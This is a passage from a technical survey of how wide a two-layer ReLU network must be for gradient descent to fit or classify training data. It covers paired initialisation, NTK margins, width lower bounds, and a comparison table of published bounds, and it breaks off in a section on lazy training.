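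For gradient descent, Munteanu and colleagues require a width of order n² log³(n/δ)/λ0² and use the step size η = λ0/(4n²m). The Gram matrix of the gradients is now mH, so the step size has to be m times smaller than Song and Yang's. The product of the step size and the Gram matrix is unchanged, so the guaranteed decay per step is the same, and reaching a squared error of ε again takes on the order of n² log(n/ε)/λ0² steps. The smaller width reduces the computation per step, which is proportional to m.

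All three logarithms in the width come from Song and Yang's estimate of the initial error for independent neurons. With paired neurons the initial output is zero, so the initial error is ‖y‖ and the proof does not need that estimate. The width then contains only one logarithm, which comes from the condition on H(0).

The duplicated neurons barely complicate the flip bound. The two copies in a pair start with the same weight vector, so at any input either both can flip or neither can. Munteanu and colleagues therefore apply Bernstein's inequality to the m/2 distinct neurons and count each one twice.

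### Other routes to a quadratic width

Song and Yang had already proved a required width that grows as n² for favourable data. In their analysis, α bounds how far the Gram matrix of a single neuron can be from its expected value, and θ/√n bounds the inner product of any two inputs. The width they require is n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴, up to logarithms, which is of order n²/λ0⁴ for nearly orthogonal inputs. But α can be as large as order n when many inputs point in similar directions. The theorem of Munteanu and colleagues has no such parameter and a smaller power of 1/λ0.

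For smooth activations, Das and Golikov obtained a required width of n²/λ0² without pairing neurons, and suspected that the same technique could not improve it. Pairing therefore matters most for the ReLU, whose gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off.

### The margin for classification

In two-class problems, each label is +1 or −1, and the network only has to give every output the correct sign. The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))), is never zero, so the aim is to bring its average below a chosen ε. Fitting arbitrary real labels requires a positive λ0, but a weaker condition is enough for classification.

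The condition that Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use is a positive NTK margin. Suppose that there is a rule v that assigns to each starting weight vector w a direction v(w) of length at most 1, such that, for every training example,

y_i · E[v(w)·x_i, counted only if w·x_i > 0] ≥ γ, with w Gaussian.

The NTK margin γ is the largest value for which such a rule exists. Suppose every neuron moves from its start w_r by a_r v(w_r)/√m, with the usual scale c = 1/√m. The combined movement has length at most 1. In a wide network, it raises y_i f(x_i) by about γ or more at every training example, as long as no neuron flips. With a larger margin, the same amount of movement separates the classes more clearly.

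Nitanda and colleagues introduced the separability assumption and explained why it is weaker than assuming that λ0 is positive. The eigenvalue λ0 is the minimum of zᵀH∞z over all vectors z of length 1, whereas the margin depends only on vectors z whose entries have the same signs as the labels. For example, if a data set contains the same input twice with the same label, λ0 is zero but the margin is unaffected.

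In the other direction, a positive λ0 guarantees a positive margin. Combining two results of Ji and Telgarsky gives γ ≥ λ0/n. A width of order γ⁻² log n is therefore never worse than n² log n/λ0², the order that the squared loss requires, and it can be much better. The two papers on classification calculate the margin for several data sets:

| Data | Margin γ | γ⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly separable with margin γ0 | at least γ0/2 | at most 4/γ0² |
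| All labels equal | at least of order 1/√d | at most of order d |
| Noisy XOR, where two of the d coordinates determine the label | at least 1/(60d) | at most 3,600d² |
| The 2d inputs ±e_i along the coordinate axes, any labels | 1/√(2n) | 2n |
| Two inputs at a small distance b with different labels | at most b/2 | at least 4/b² |

Ji and Telgarsky showed that, for random labels, the margin γ is at most of order 1/√n with probability 0.9. The noisy XOR data can contain as many as 2^d examples, so its margin may shrink only as 1/log n. A width that depends on γ can therefore be small for a large data set with a clear pattern in its labels.

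The margin γ can also be zero. Munteanu and colleagues label the corners of a d-dimensional cube by the parity of their number of negative coordinates and show that γ = 0 when d is odd. For odd d of three or more, the network cannot classify every corner correctly at any width. Changing the sign of x reverses its label, so f(x) − f(−x) would need the same sign as the label of x at every corner. But this difference is linear in x, and no linear function matches the labels' signs at every corner.

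### The reference-point bound

The logistic proof does not follow the error along eigenvectors. It compares gradient descent with a fixed set of weights V, the reference point. Let W_t be all the hidden weights after t steps, and let L_t(V) be the average loss if example i received the prediction ∇f_i(W_t)·V, where ∇f_i(W_t) is the gradient of f(x_i) at the current weights. For the averaged loss L and any step size η up to 1, Ji and Telgarsky proved that

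ηL(W_t) ≤ ‖W_t − V‖² − ‖W_(t+1) − V‖² + 2ηL_t(V).

The proof expands the squared distance to V after one step:

‖W_(t+1) − V‖² = ‖W_t − V‖² − 2η∇L(W_t)·(W_t − V) + η²‖∇L(W_t)‖².

For a ReLU network without offsets, ∇f_i(W)·W = f(x_i) at every W. Since the logistic loss is convex, this implies that ∇L(W_t)·(W_t − V) is at least L(W_t) − L_t(V). The squared length of the gradient is at most L(W_t), because the size of the logistic loss's slope is at most 1 and at most the loss itself. Substituting both bounds gives the inequality.

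Adding it up over T steps cancels all the intermediate distances, so

average of L(W_t) ≤ ‖W_0 − V‖²/(ηT) + 2 × average of L_t(V).

Gradient descent thus reaches a low loss if some reference point is near the start and predicts well with the gradients at every step. Ji and Telgarsky choose V = W_0 + ρU, where U has the row a_r v(w_r)/√m for neuron r. Since U has length at most 1, V is within ρ of W_0. If every example satisfies y_i∇f_i(W_t)·V ≥ log(4/ε) at every step t, then L_t(V) is at most ε/4. The average loss over T = 2ρ²/(ηε) steps is then at most ε, so at least one of these steps has a loss of at most ε.

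### Which terms disappear

The quantity y_i∇f_i(W_t)·V is the sum of three terms:

- the starting output, y_i f(x_i) at W_0
- the flip term, y_i(∇f_i(W_t) − ∇f_i(W_0))·W_0
- the progress term, ρ y_i∇f_i(W_t)·U.

With independent neurons, the starting output can be as negative as −√(2 log(4n/δ)), so the progress term has to outweigh it. This leads Ji and Telgarsky to choose

ρ = (4/γ)(√(2 log(4n/δ)) + log(4/ε)).

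The flip term is the reason for the large width. A neuron that flips at x_i must have started within its travel distance of the hyperplane w·x_i = 0. That distance is at most 4ρ/(γ√m), so one flipped neuron contributes at most 4ρ/(γm) to the flip term. The share of neurons that can flip is at most 4ρ/(γ√m) + γ²/16. Multiplying the contribution by the number of such neurons gives

|flip term| ≤ 16ρ²/(γ²√m) + ργ/4.

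The progress term is at least 3ργ/4. For the flip term to be no larger than ργ/2, the width must be at least 4096ρ²/γ⁶. Since ρ² contains a factor 1/γ², the required width is of order γ⁻⁸ log n for a fixed ε.

Munteanu and colleagues remove both obstacles by initialising neurons in pairs, which makes the starting output exactly zero. They keep c = 1/√m but multiply the starting weights by a very large number β, which leaves the output at zero. A neuron's gradient depends on whether the neuron is on, not on the length of its weight vector, so the steps do not grow with β. With η = 1, each neuron moves at most 1/√m per step and T/√m over T steps. If β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ every neuron starts further than this from every hyperplane w·x_i = 0. In that case no neuron flips at any training input, so the gradients do not change and the flip term is zero.

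| Term | Independent neurons | Pairs with large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting output | at least −√(2 log(4n/δ)) | 0 |
| Flip term | at least −ργ/2, if m ≥ 4096ρ²/γ⁶ | 0 |
| Progress term | at least 3ργ/4 | at least ργ/2, if m ≥ 16 log(2n/δ)/γ² |

Only the progress term still constrains the width. At the start, it is ρ times an average over m/2 independent neurons, whose values lie between −1 and 1 and have a mean of at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is above γ/2 at all n examples with high probability if m ≥ 16 log(2n/δ)/γ². Setting ρ = 2 log(4/ε)/γ is then enough, and training takes about 8 log²(4/ε)/(γ²ε) steps.

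For n = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the required width falls from about 8 × 10¹⁴ to about 20,000 neurons. People can train networks of this size, unlike networks of the widths required for the squared loss. The same substitution improves Ji and Telgarsky's guarantee for new data. With on the order of 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples, up to logarithms, a network of this smaller width misclassifies at most a fraction ε of new inputs.

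### What the large weights contribute

Pairing alone would not have achieved this. With β = 1, pairing makes the initial output zero, which removes the logarithm of n from ρ. But the two copies in a pair move apart during training, and one can flip while the other does not, so the flip term remains and the proof still requires a width of order γ⁻⁸. Large weights alone would not have worked either, because the initial output of independent neurons grows in proportion to β.

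More recent work is consistent with this. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, use symmetric pairs in the last hidden layer of a network with L hidden layers and keep standard Gaussian weights. They also compare gradient descent with a reference point, and they require a width of order L¹⁶/γ⁸. They describe the symmetry as a simplification that does not affect the main results. In a deeper network, enlarging one layer's weights also enlarges the gradients of the other layers, so the two-layer argument does not carry over directly. Munteanu and colleagues suggest that an extension may be possible with an extra factor polynomial in L.

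The two-layer theorem needs an extremely large scale β, about 3 × 10¹³ in the example with 20,000 neurons. One step moves a neuron's whole weight vector by at most 0.007, while neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 3 × 10¹³ are about 0.004 apart, so ordinary arithmetic would round most of the updates away. A program could store the changes separately from the starting weights, but it would then be training a linear model, because no neuron flips and f(x_i) is exactly linear in the weights throughout training. The theorem is therefore strong evidence that about γ⁻² log n random ReLU gradients are enough to separate the data, but it gives little information about how a network with ordinary weights trains at that width.

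### Alternating labels on a circle

To find out how much further the width could fall, Munteanu and colleagues study n equally spaced points on the unit circle with labels that alternate between +1 and −1, where n is a multiple of 4. A neuron is on at half of the points, and the contributions of these points almost cancel because neighbouring points have opposite labels. The best rule v moves each neuron almost at right angles to its starting direction. Their formula gives a margin of 1/(n cos(π/n)) for this rule, just above 1/n.

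Any network needs about n/6 neurons to classify these points, however its weights are chosen. Munteanu and colleagues prove this by shrinking each point towards the origin until it lies on the diamond |x_1| + |x_2| = 1. This does not change the sign of the output, since f(sx) = s f(x) for positive s. Around the diamond, f is piecewise linear and can bend only at the four corners and at the two places where each neuron switches on or off, so a network with m neurons has at most 2m + 4 bends. Three consecutive points have labels such as +, −, +, which no linear function matches. Each of the n/3 separate triples therefore needs a bend, so m ≥ n/6 − 2. Since γ is about 1/n, the width must be at least of order 1/γ.

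This argument uses only the signs of the outputs, so it also applies to the squared loss, where the width must be at least of order n for some data sets. The circle violates the assumption of the squared-loss theorem, because for n ≥ 8 it contains more than two opposite pairs in two dimensions, which makes λ0 zero. Points on an open half-circle with alternating labels avoid this problem and give a lower bound of the same order. For such data, the remaining gap is between n and n²/λ0².

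A stronger lower bound on width holds for any proof that starts by showing the gradients at initialisation separate the classes. The points on the circle form n/4 groups of four neighbours. If no neuron's boundary passes between the points of a group, the linearised network is a single linear function on that group and must misclassify at least one of its points. A random neuron's boundary passes through a given group with probability 6/n. Hitting every group at least once is the coupon collector's problem, so it takes on the order of n log n random neurons, or γ⁻¹ log n. Ji and Telgarsky had earlier used the noisy XOR data to prove a bound of the same kind, of order γ^(−1/2). A network below these thresholds may still learn once its neurons have moved, but proving this would require tracking their movement.

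The upper bound of γ⁻² log n is tight only for the choice of U in the proof. On the circle, the values averaged in the progress term have a mean of about 1/n but vary by a constant amount. Their average over m/2 neurons therefore fluctuates by about 1/√m, which must be smaller than γ. Munteanu and colleagues show that at each point the chosen U fails with probability at least of order exp(−4mγ²/3). Keeping the sum of these probabilities over all n points small requires a width of order γ⁻² log n.

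In two dimensions, another choice of U lowers the required width to order γ⁻¹ log n. Munteanu and colleagues divide the plane into cones, count how many neurons start in each, and rescale the movements in each cone to correct for having too many or too few neurons there. But the number of cones grows like (1/γ)^(d−1), so the method is no better than the general bound in three dimensions and worse in higher dimensions.

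Munteanu and colleagues conjecture that the required width is of order γ⁻² in general. They propose as a hard case 1/γ² random points with random labels on a sphere in about log(1/γ) dimensions. If the margin there is of order γ, a network that classifies all the points has to encode 1/γ² random bits in its weights. Each neuron can store only a number of bits polynomial in log(1/γ), so the width must be at least of order γ⁻², up to logarithmic factors. Ji and Telgarsky's bound for random labels implies that the margin is at most of order γ, but no one has shown that it is that large. The argument depends on the low dimension. The n = 2d inputs ±e_i also have a margin of order 1/√n for every labelling, but there each neuron has n/2 weights, so even a few neurons have more weights than there are labels.

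## What counts as mild overparameterisation

Even when neurons are initialised in cancelling pairs, the proofs for the squared loss on arbitrary inputs require about n² neurons for n training examples, or a hundred million for ten thousand examples. Whether that counts as mild depends on what the width is compared with, and papers use "mild" and "moderate" for at least three different comparisons.

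### Three yardsticks

Du et al. and Song and Yang compare the number of neurons, m, with the number of examples, n, so "quadratic" here means that m is of order n².

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi compare the number of trained parameters, md, with the number of training examples, n. MNIST has 60,000 training examples with 784 pixels each. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has one neuron for every 60 examples, but about 13 trained weights for each example.

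It is easy to confuse the two. A width of n² means n²d parameters, whereas n² parameters means a width of n²/d. Whether a result holds for smooth activations or for the ReLU also matters. In a comparison table, Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, list Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's result for the ReLU as requiring n² parameters. That figure belongs to their theorem for smooth activations. For the ReLU they require n⁴/d² parameters, which is n² only when d is about as large as n. (This Song is not the Song of Song and Yang.)

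Work on target networks, where the labels come from another network with k neurons, uses a third definition. In this work, overparameterisation is mild if m is slightly larger than k, for example k + 1. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) cites two papers on such problems with "mild" or "mildly" in their titles.

*When Both Layers Learn* (2026) studies a network with no surplus neurons. The target is a linear function, which a ReLU network can represent with two neurons because z = σ(z) − σ(−z), and the trained network has exactly two. Starting from small random weights in both layers, gradient descent learns the target with high probability once n is at least a constant times d. The network has only 2d hidden weights, so for larger n it has fewer parameters than examples and succeeds only because the labels are linear; it could not fit arbitrary ones. The bounds below hold for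 arbitrary labels, where there is no target network whose width can be compared with that of the trained network.

### The floors

For inputs in general position, a two-layer network of width m needs md to be at least of order n to fit n examples in d dimensions. The hyperplane construction of Bubeck and colleagues matches this bound up to a constant. Random inputs on a sphere are in general position with probability one. For 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, the bound requires about 100 neurons, and 400 are enough for weights that fit the examples to exist.

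For the worst inputs, m must be at least of order n, whatever the dimension. The half-circle of points with alternating labels gave this bound in two dimensions, and we can place the same points in a plane inside a 100-dimensional space. Only the part of each weight vector that lies in this plane affects the outputs at these points, so the other 98 dimensions do not reduce the number of neurons needed.

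A convergence theorem for md of order n must therefore depend on some property of the data, such as the smallest eigenvalue λ0. Song and Yang list two open problems, which they credit to Yin Tat Lee. The first is whether gradient descent trains a ReLU network when m is of order n, and the second is whether it does so even when md is of order n, in both cases up to logarithms and factors that depend on the data. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, reports that several authors have loosely conjectured the stronger version for random data.

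### What a frozen hidden layer achieves

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also describe a baseline that keeps the hidden weights at their random values and trains only the output weights. This is linear regression on the activations of the m neurons, so it needs no theory of non-convex optimisation. It has an exact solution for every set of labels if the n × m matrix of activations has rank n, which requires m ≥ n. They prove that a width of order n log²(n)/λ̃ is enough, where λ̃ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected Gram matrix of these activations.

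If a theorem about training the hidden layer requires many more than n neurons, it requires a wider network than a method that leaves the hidden layer random. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi conclude that theory should aim for networks with only slightly more parameters than examples. When d is large, such networks have far fewer neurons than examples.

### Smooth activations with a trained hidden layer

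In their own theorems, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi train only the hidden weights. They fix half of the output weights at ‖y‖/√(mn) and the other half at −‖y‖/√(mn). For labels of size 1, this gives the usual scale c = 1/√m.

The stability argument for smooth activations bounded the change in the Jacobian J, the matrix of output gradients, by a multiple of √(n/m)·D, where D is the total distance that the weights move. In this bound, √n can be replaced with ‖X‖, the largest singular value of the data matrix. With an initial error of order √n, the required width becomes

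m ≥ C·n‖X‖²/λ0².

If all the inputs are nearly parallel, ‖X‖² is close to n and the required width stays at n². If they point in many directions, as random inputs do, ‖X‖² is about n/d and the required width falls to n²/d, so the condition becomes √(md) ≥ Cn.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state the condition with quantities that are easier to calculate than λ0. They define

κ(X) = √(d/n)·‖X‖ / σ_min(X∗X)²

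and require √(md) to be at least a constant times κ(X)·n. Here σ_min(X∗X)² is the Khatri-Rao lower bound on λ0, up to a constant, so κ(X) is large if two inputs nearly coincide. For random inputs on the sphere with n between d and a small constant times d², κ(X) is of constant size.

In that case, with the softplus activation, the error after k steps is at most 3(1 − c₁d/n)^k‖y‖, and the weights stay within a distance of order √n of their initial values. The failure probability contains a term of order 1/n, which Song and colleagues criticise because it does not shrink as the width grows.

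The proof only needs the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) to stay above a fixed fraction of λ0. It does not need H(0) to match H∞ entry by entry, which would take on the order of n²/λ0² neurons, more than n²/d. A matrix Chernoff bound guarantees the eigenvalue condition with order ‖X‖² log(n)/λ0 neurons, because each neuron contributes a matrix of norm at most ‖X‖² to the average. For random inputs this is about (n/d) log n, the parameter floor times a logarithm. The remaining width keeps the Gram matrix stable during training.

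### The price of the kink

For the ReLU, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require √(md) ≥ C·n²/d for the same random inputs, which means a width on the order of n⁴/d³. For n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is roughly 10¹⁰ neurons, compared with 10⁶ for smooth activations.

Counting flipped neurons gives the same exponents. Fix an input x_i, and let E be the sum over all neurons of the squared change in w_r·x_i. A neuron can flip at x_i only if it started within some distance b of the boundary or if w_r·x_i changed by more than b. About mb neurons started that close, and at most E/b² changed that much. Setting b = (E/m)^(1/3) makes these two counts equal, so the share of neurons that flip is at most about 2(E/m)^(1/3).

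The squared norm of the change in J is at most ‖X‖² times the largest share of flipped neurons at any input. It has to stay below a fraction of λ0. Since the inputs have length 1, E is at most D², which is of order n/λ0. Substituting this gives

m ≥ C·n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴.

For nearly parallel inputs, ‖X‖² is about n, and the result is Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴. For random inputs it is n⁴/d³.

### Two ways for the activations to change too much

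Razborov further lowered the sufficient width for the ReLU to the larger of n and n⁴/d⁴, up to logarithms, which is 10⁸ neurons in the example. For a given width m, the number of examples n may be at most of order min(m, d·m^(1/4)).

The improvement comes from a better estimate of E. The bound E ≤ D² holds for each input separately, but the weights cannot move that far along every input at once. The sum of E over all n inputs is at most D²‖X‖², which is of order n²/d for random inputs. The average of E is therefore at most of order n/d, instead of n. If E had this average value at every input, the previous calculation would give a width of n⁴/d⁴.

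E could be much larger than its average at a few inputs, and as large as n at a single input. But the data matrix restricted to a set of at most d random inputs has a norm of order 1 instead of √(n/d), so the flips on such a set matter less. The squared norm of the change they cause in J is about (n/m)^(1/3), which is small once m is well above n.

Razborov describes two ways a network can leave the regime where its Gram matrix stays nearly fixed. A very large number of neuron-example pairs can change their activation, which the condition n ≤ d·m^(1/4) prevents, or a smaller number of changes can be concentrated on a few inputs, which the condition n ≤ m prevents.

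The rigorous proof has to control every subset of the inputs at once. It also has to show that the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) stays large after deleting any sufficiently small set of neurons. Razborov lists all such facts as deterministic properties of the data and the starting weights, and proves that random draws have them with high probability. The rest of the proof is deterministic. An adversary can therefore choose the labels after seeing both the data and the starting weights, as long as the labels have the right order of magnitude.

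Translated to the scale c = 1/√m, the theorem also requires a hidden-layer step size of order d/(nm) or smaller, whereas Oymak and Soltanolkotabi allow d/n. The number of steps needed for the guarantee therefore grows in proportion to the width.

### Letting the output layer help

When both layers train, Du and colleagues discard the part of the Gram matrix that comes from the output weights. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, instead discards the hidden-layer part and keeps only the inner products of the hidden activations.

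The method avoids counting flips, because |σ(a) − σ(b)| is never larger than |a − b|. If the hidden weights move a short distance, the activations change only slightly, however many neurons flip. The method cannot work when m < n, because the n × m matrix of activations would then have rank below n.

Nguyen shows that a width of n is enough if the starting weights are specially chosen. The output weights start at zero. The hidden weights are chosen so that the activation matrix has rank n, then multiplied by a large factor β. As β grows, so do the gradients of the output weights, and the output layer learns so fast that the hidden layer changes little. In the limit, training is the same as in the frozen-layer baseline.

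Nguyen requires a width of order n² for the more standard LeCun initialisation, which draws the hidden weights with variance 1/d and the output weights with variance 1/m. For inputs of length √d, the network's initial function has the same distribution as with c = 1/√m and standard Gaussian weights in both layers, but the layers learn at different speeds. The exponent 2 comes from the proof's limit of 1 on the total distance the output weights may move.

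Polaczyk and Cyranka (2022), in *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of SGD for Shallow Neural Networks*, reduced this to n^1.25. They track the integral of the square root of the loss over time. This integral limits how far the weights have moved, and therefore how much the smallest singular value of the activation matrix has fallen. That in turn limits how fast the integral can grow. This gives a differential inequality whose solutions stay bounded if a certain combination of starting quantities is small. Under LeCun's initialisation, the largest term in this combination is about n^2.5/m², so the width m must exceed n^1.25.

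Their theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with any batch size and a small enough step size, but it doesn't specify how small. When they adapt the method to train only the hidden layer, the required width is n⁵/d⁴, which is worse than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's n⁴/d³ whenever d is below n. Their improvement therefore comes from training the output layer.

Song and colleagues train both layers with a smooth activation. Let μ and ν be the smallest and largest singular values of the Jacobian at initialisation, and let B be the most the Jacobian can change per unit of distance. Within a distance μ/(2B) of initialisation, the smallest singular value stays above μ/2. In this region the loss satisfies a Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, L ≤ ‖∇L‖²/(2α) for some α > 0, as linear regression does with α = λ_min. This condition bounds the length of the training path by a multiple of ν√L(0)/μ², so training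 never leaves the region if the initial loss L(0) is at most a constant times μ⁶/(B²ν²).

For random inputs, this gives a width of n^(3/2)/d, or n^(3/2) parameters, hence "subquadratic" in the title. Song and colleagues also bound μ by the smallest singular value of the activation matrix, so m must be at least n. In the example, both requirements give 10⁴ neurons.

Two assumptions make this figure look better than it is. First, the output weights must stay bounded throughout training, not just at initialisation. Song and colleagues suggest enforcing this with a projection step but leave that to future work. Second, they assume that the label vector has length at most 1, so n labels of equal size would each have size at most 1/√n. With labels of size 1 and hidden weights of unit variance, their condition becomes m ≥ n^(3/2)/√d, which is 10⁵.

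However, their bound on the path length is loose. It contains the factor ν/μ, about √n here, which is absent from the stability proof's bound on the total distance under gradient flow. With the gradient flow bound, and still assuming bounded output weights, stability for labels of size 1 would need only about n/√d neurons. The rank of the activation matrix would then be the only remaining obstacle, as it is when the hidden layer is frozen.

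### When the layers learn at different rates

Razborov's theorem makes the role of the output layer explicit by giving each layer its own step size. Let q be the output layer's step size divided by the hidden layer's, for weights that start at order 1 in both layers. Ignoring logarithms, and always assuming that m is larger than n, gradient descent converges in each of these cases:

- n is below d·m^(1/4), and q is below m/n. The proof relies on the hidden layer to reduce the error, so the output weights must not change too quickly.
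- n is below d·m^(1/4), and q is above n²/(dm). Here both layers are guaranteed to reduce the error quickly.
- q is above 1 + n/d. The output layer alone is fast enough, and there is no further condition on the width.

For n = 10,000 and d = 100, the first two ranges of q overlap once the width reaches 10⁸, so the theorem then applies for every ratio. Between 10⁴ and 10⁸ neurons, it applies only if the output layer learns at least about a hundred times faster than the hidden layer. Ordinary gradient descent has q = 1, so the theorem covers it only when the width is at least 10⁸.

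For LeCun's initialisation, Razborov derives a width of max(n, n²/d), which is 10⁶ neurons in the example. Polaczyk and Cyranka's n^1.25 is smaller there, but Razborov's bound is smaller when d exceeds n^0.75.

### The bounds side by side

The table gives the values of these bounds for 10,000 random inputs on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions, leaving out constants, logarithms and powers of λ0. The labels have size 1 except in the theorem of Song and colleagues. All the results are stated for the usual scale or an equivalent, except Song and colleagues', those in the last two rows, and Munteanu and colleagues', which uses pairs and c = 1.

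| Result | Activation | Trained layers | Inputs covered | Width | n = 10⁴, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | hidden | any, λ0 > 0 | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Song and Yang | ReLU | hidden | any, λ0 > 0 | n⁴/d² | 10¹² |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | hidden | any, λ0 > 0 | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | ReLU | hidden | any, λ0 > 0 | n² | 10⁸ |
| Razborov | ReLU | hidden | random | max(n, n⁴/d⁴) | 10⁸ |
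| Nguyen | ReLU | both | random | n² | 10⁸ |
| Polaczyk and Cyranka | ReLU | both | random | n^1.25 | 10⁵ |
| Razborov, fast output layer | ReLU | both | random | n | 10⁴ |
| Das and Golikov | smooth | hidden | any distinct | n² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | hidden | any, λ0 > 0 | n²/d | 10⁶ |
| Song and colleagues | smooth | both | well spread | max(n, n^(3/2)/d) | 10⁴ |
| Frozen hidden layer | either | output | well spread | n | 10⁴ |
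| Parameter count | either | none | general position | n/d | 10² |

The rows hold under different assumptions, so they are not a ranking. Razborov's 10⁸ improves on Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's 10¹⁰ for the same network, but only for random inputs. Das and Golikov's 10⁸ matches that of Munteanu and colleagues, but the two results are for different activations and output scales.

Some entries depend on how one reads the theorem. The 10¹² for Song and Yang comes from their data-dependent bound n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴, where α and θ² are both about n/d for random inputs. Their worst-case bound, n⁴/λ0⁴, would give 10¹⁶. Razborov notes that a more careful reading of Du and colleagues' proof saves a factor of d, which would lower their entry from 10²⁴ to 10²².

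The example also lies just outside the range of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's corollaries for random inputs. In 100 dimensions, the Khatri-Rao product X∗X has only 5,050 distinct columns, so σ_min(X∗X) is zero for 10,000 inputs. The table's entries come from the more general versions of their theorems, which use λ0 directly. For the ReLU in this example, the series for H∞ gives λ0 ≈ 0.09, since the terms beyond ρ² act almost like a multiple of the identity. The omitted factor λ0⁻⁴ is about 15,000, and λ0⁻² is about 120.

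Knowing that the data are random greatly reduces the required width. If the inputs are only known to be at least Δ apart, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require n⁹‖X‖⁶/Δ⁴ neurons for the ReLU. With the value of ‖X‖ from the example and Δ = 1, this is 10⁴² instead of 10¹⁰. The general lower bound on λ0 introduces a factor of n⁸ into the required width, as it does for Zou and Gu.

No theorem in the table covers networks with fewer than n neurons, although the parameter count would allow n/d. The best of them only match the frozen-layer baseline in number of neurons, and a network with 10⁴ neurons still has 100 weights per example. Experiments by Razborov, and by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, suggest that gradient descent succeeds almost down to md = n.

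### Just above the parameter floor

In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong prove that a simpler model, the neural tangent model, can fit the data exactly with close to the minimum number of parameters. This model is the network's linear approximation around its random start. It has md parameters, and its features are the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The result holds for arbitrary labels when the inputs are uniform on a sphere and n and d grow together polynomially.

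If md exceeds n by a fixed power of log(md), this model fits any labels with high probability, and gradient descent finds the fit because the problem is linear regression. When md < n, the model cannot fit all labels, because the n × n Gram matrix H(0) has rank at most md. In simulations with d = 20, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) changed sharply from zero to positive near md = n.

The proof shows that H(0) is close to H∞, and that H∞ is close to the Gram matrix of a low-degree polynomial kernel plus a positive multiple of the identity. The identity term comes from the high-degree part of the activation and keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. The result is more precise than the Chernoff estimate above because it describes all the eigenvalues, not only the smallest.

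A real network also trains at this width if we can choose the output scale c. As with orthogonal inputs, cancelling pairs and a large enough c prevent any flips, so it is enough for the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) to be positive. Only m/2 neurons are independent, so md/2 must exceed n times the power of the logarithm. Ignoring logarithms, this means a few hundred neurons in the example.

Such a network is effectively a linear model. The hard case in the table is therefore a narrow network with an ordinary output scale, where the neurons move and flip.

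### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers have mostly changed the problem instead of lowering these exponents. In 2025, Li and colleagues still gave the width n⁶/λ0⁴ and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's parameter count as the reference points for the squared loss, and polylogarithmic widths for classification.

Park and colleagues give an explicit width for their localised initialisation in a fixed input dimension. Their bound contains the term n⁹/r³, where r is a parameter between 4 and n, so it is at least n⁶ even for the best choice of r. Their exponent is not comparable with those in the table, because they aim for accurate prediction after fitting noisy labels, which is harder than interpolation, and because λ0 shrinks as n grows in a fixed dimension.

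Dana and colleagues need only log n neurons, a far milder width than anything in the table, but their input dimension is of order n², so the number of parameters is of order n² log n. That is slightly more than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require for smooth activations, and the excess comes from the dimension instead of the width. For 10,000 examples, the inputs would need about 10⁸ coordinates. Dana and colleagues would most like to lower the required dimension to d ≥ Cn, which they expect to need new techniques. The log n neurons would then have about n log n parameters, a count already achieved for exactly orthogonal inputs.

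## How these conditions compare with the neural tangent kernel regime

Most of the proofs behind these widths show that the Gram matrix stays close to its initial value, so the network trains almost like a linear model whose features are the network's initial gradients. This is called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, or lazy training. Whether a network is in this regime depends as much on the output scale and starting weights as on the number of neurons, so a network can be in it at a small width and outside it at a large one.

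### The regime and its signs

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that, for smooth activations in the limit of infinite width, it is deterministic at initialisation and stays constant over any fixed period of training with the squared loss. The initial kernel depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the starting weights. Their networks can have any number of layers, each with a factor of 1 over the square root of its width, which for two layers corresponds to c = 1/√m. With a constant Gram matrix, the errors evolve exactly as in linear regression, with H∞ in place of XXᵀ.

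The hidden weights still contribute to learning in this limit. Jacot and colleagues note that each neuron's activation changes less as the width grows, but the combined effect of all the neurons stays significant. The limit does not specify how wide a network must be, so finite widths come from proofs such as that of Du and colleagues.

At finite width, three measurements show how close a network is to the regime:

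- the relative movement of the hidden weights, ‖W(t) − W(0)‖/‖W(0)‖, where W contains all the hidden weights and the norm is the root of the sum of squares
- the share of neuron-example pairs whose activation flips during training
- the change in the Gram matrix, or at least in its smallest eigenvalue.

With frozen output weights, the input weights of ReLU neurons can grow a lot without changing H, as long as they don't cross any hyperplane w·x_i = 0. Gradient descent can also converge when H changes, provided its smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number.

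At the usual scale, the parameter count md roughly indicates when the weights stop being nearly fixed. The stability proof bounds their total movement by √(2/λ0)‖e(0)‖, which is of order √n. Gaussian starting weights have a total length of about √(md), so the relative movement is at most of order √(n/(md)). With n² parameters and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 1%, but when md is close to n it is of order 1.

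### Laziness as a matter of scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the regime is due to a choice of scaling, which is often implicit, and is not specific to wide networks or even to neural networks. They compare two effects of a small gradient step, the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the Jacobian J, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than J changes. For the squared loss, this holds when

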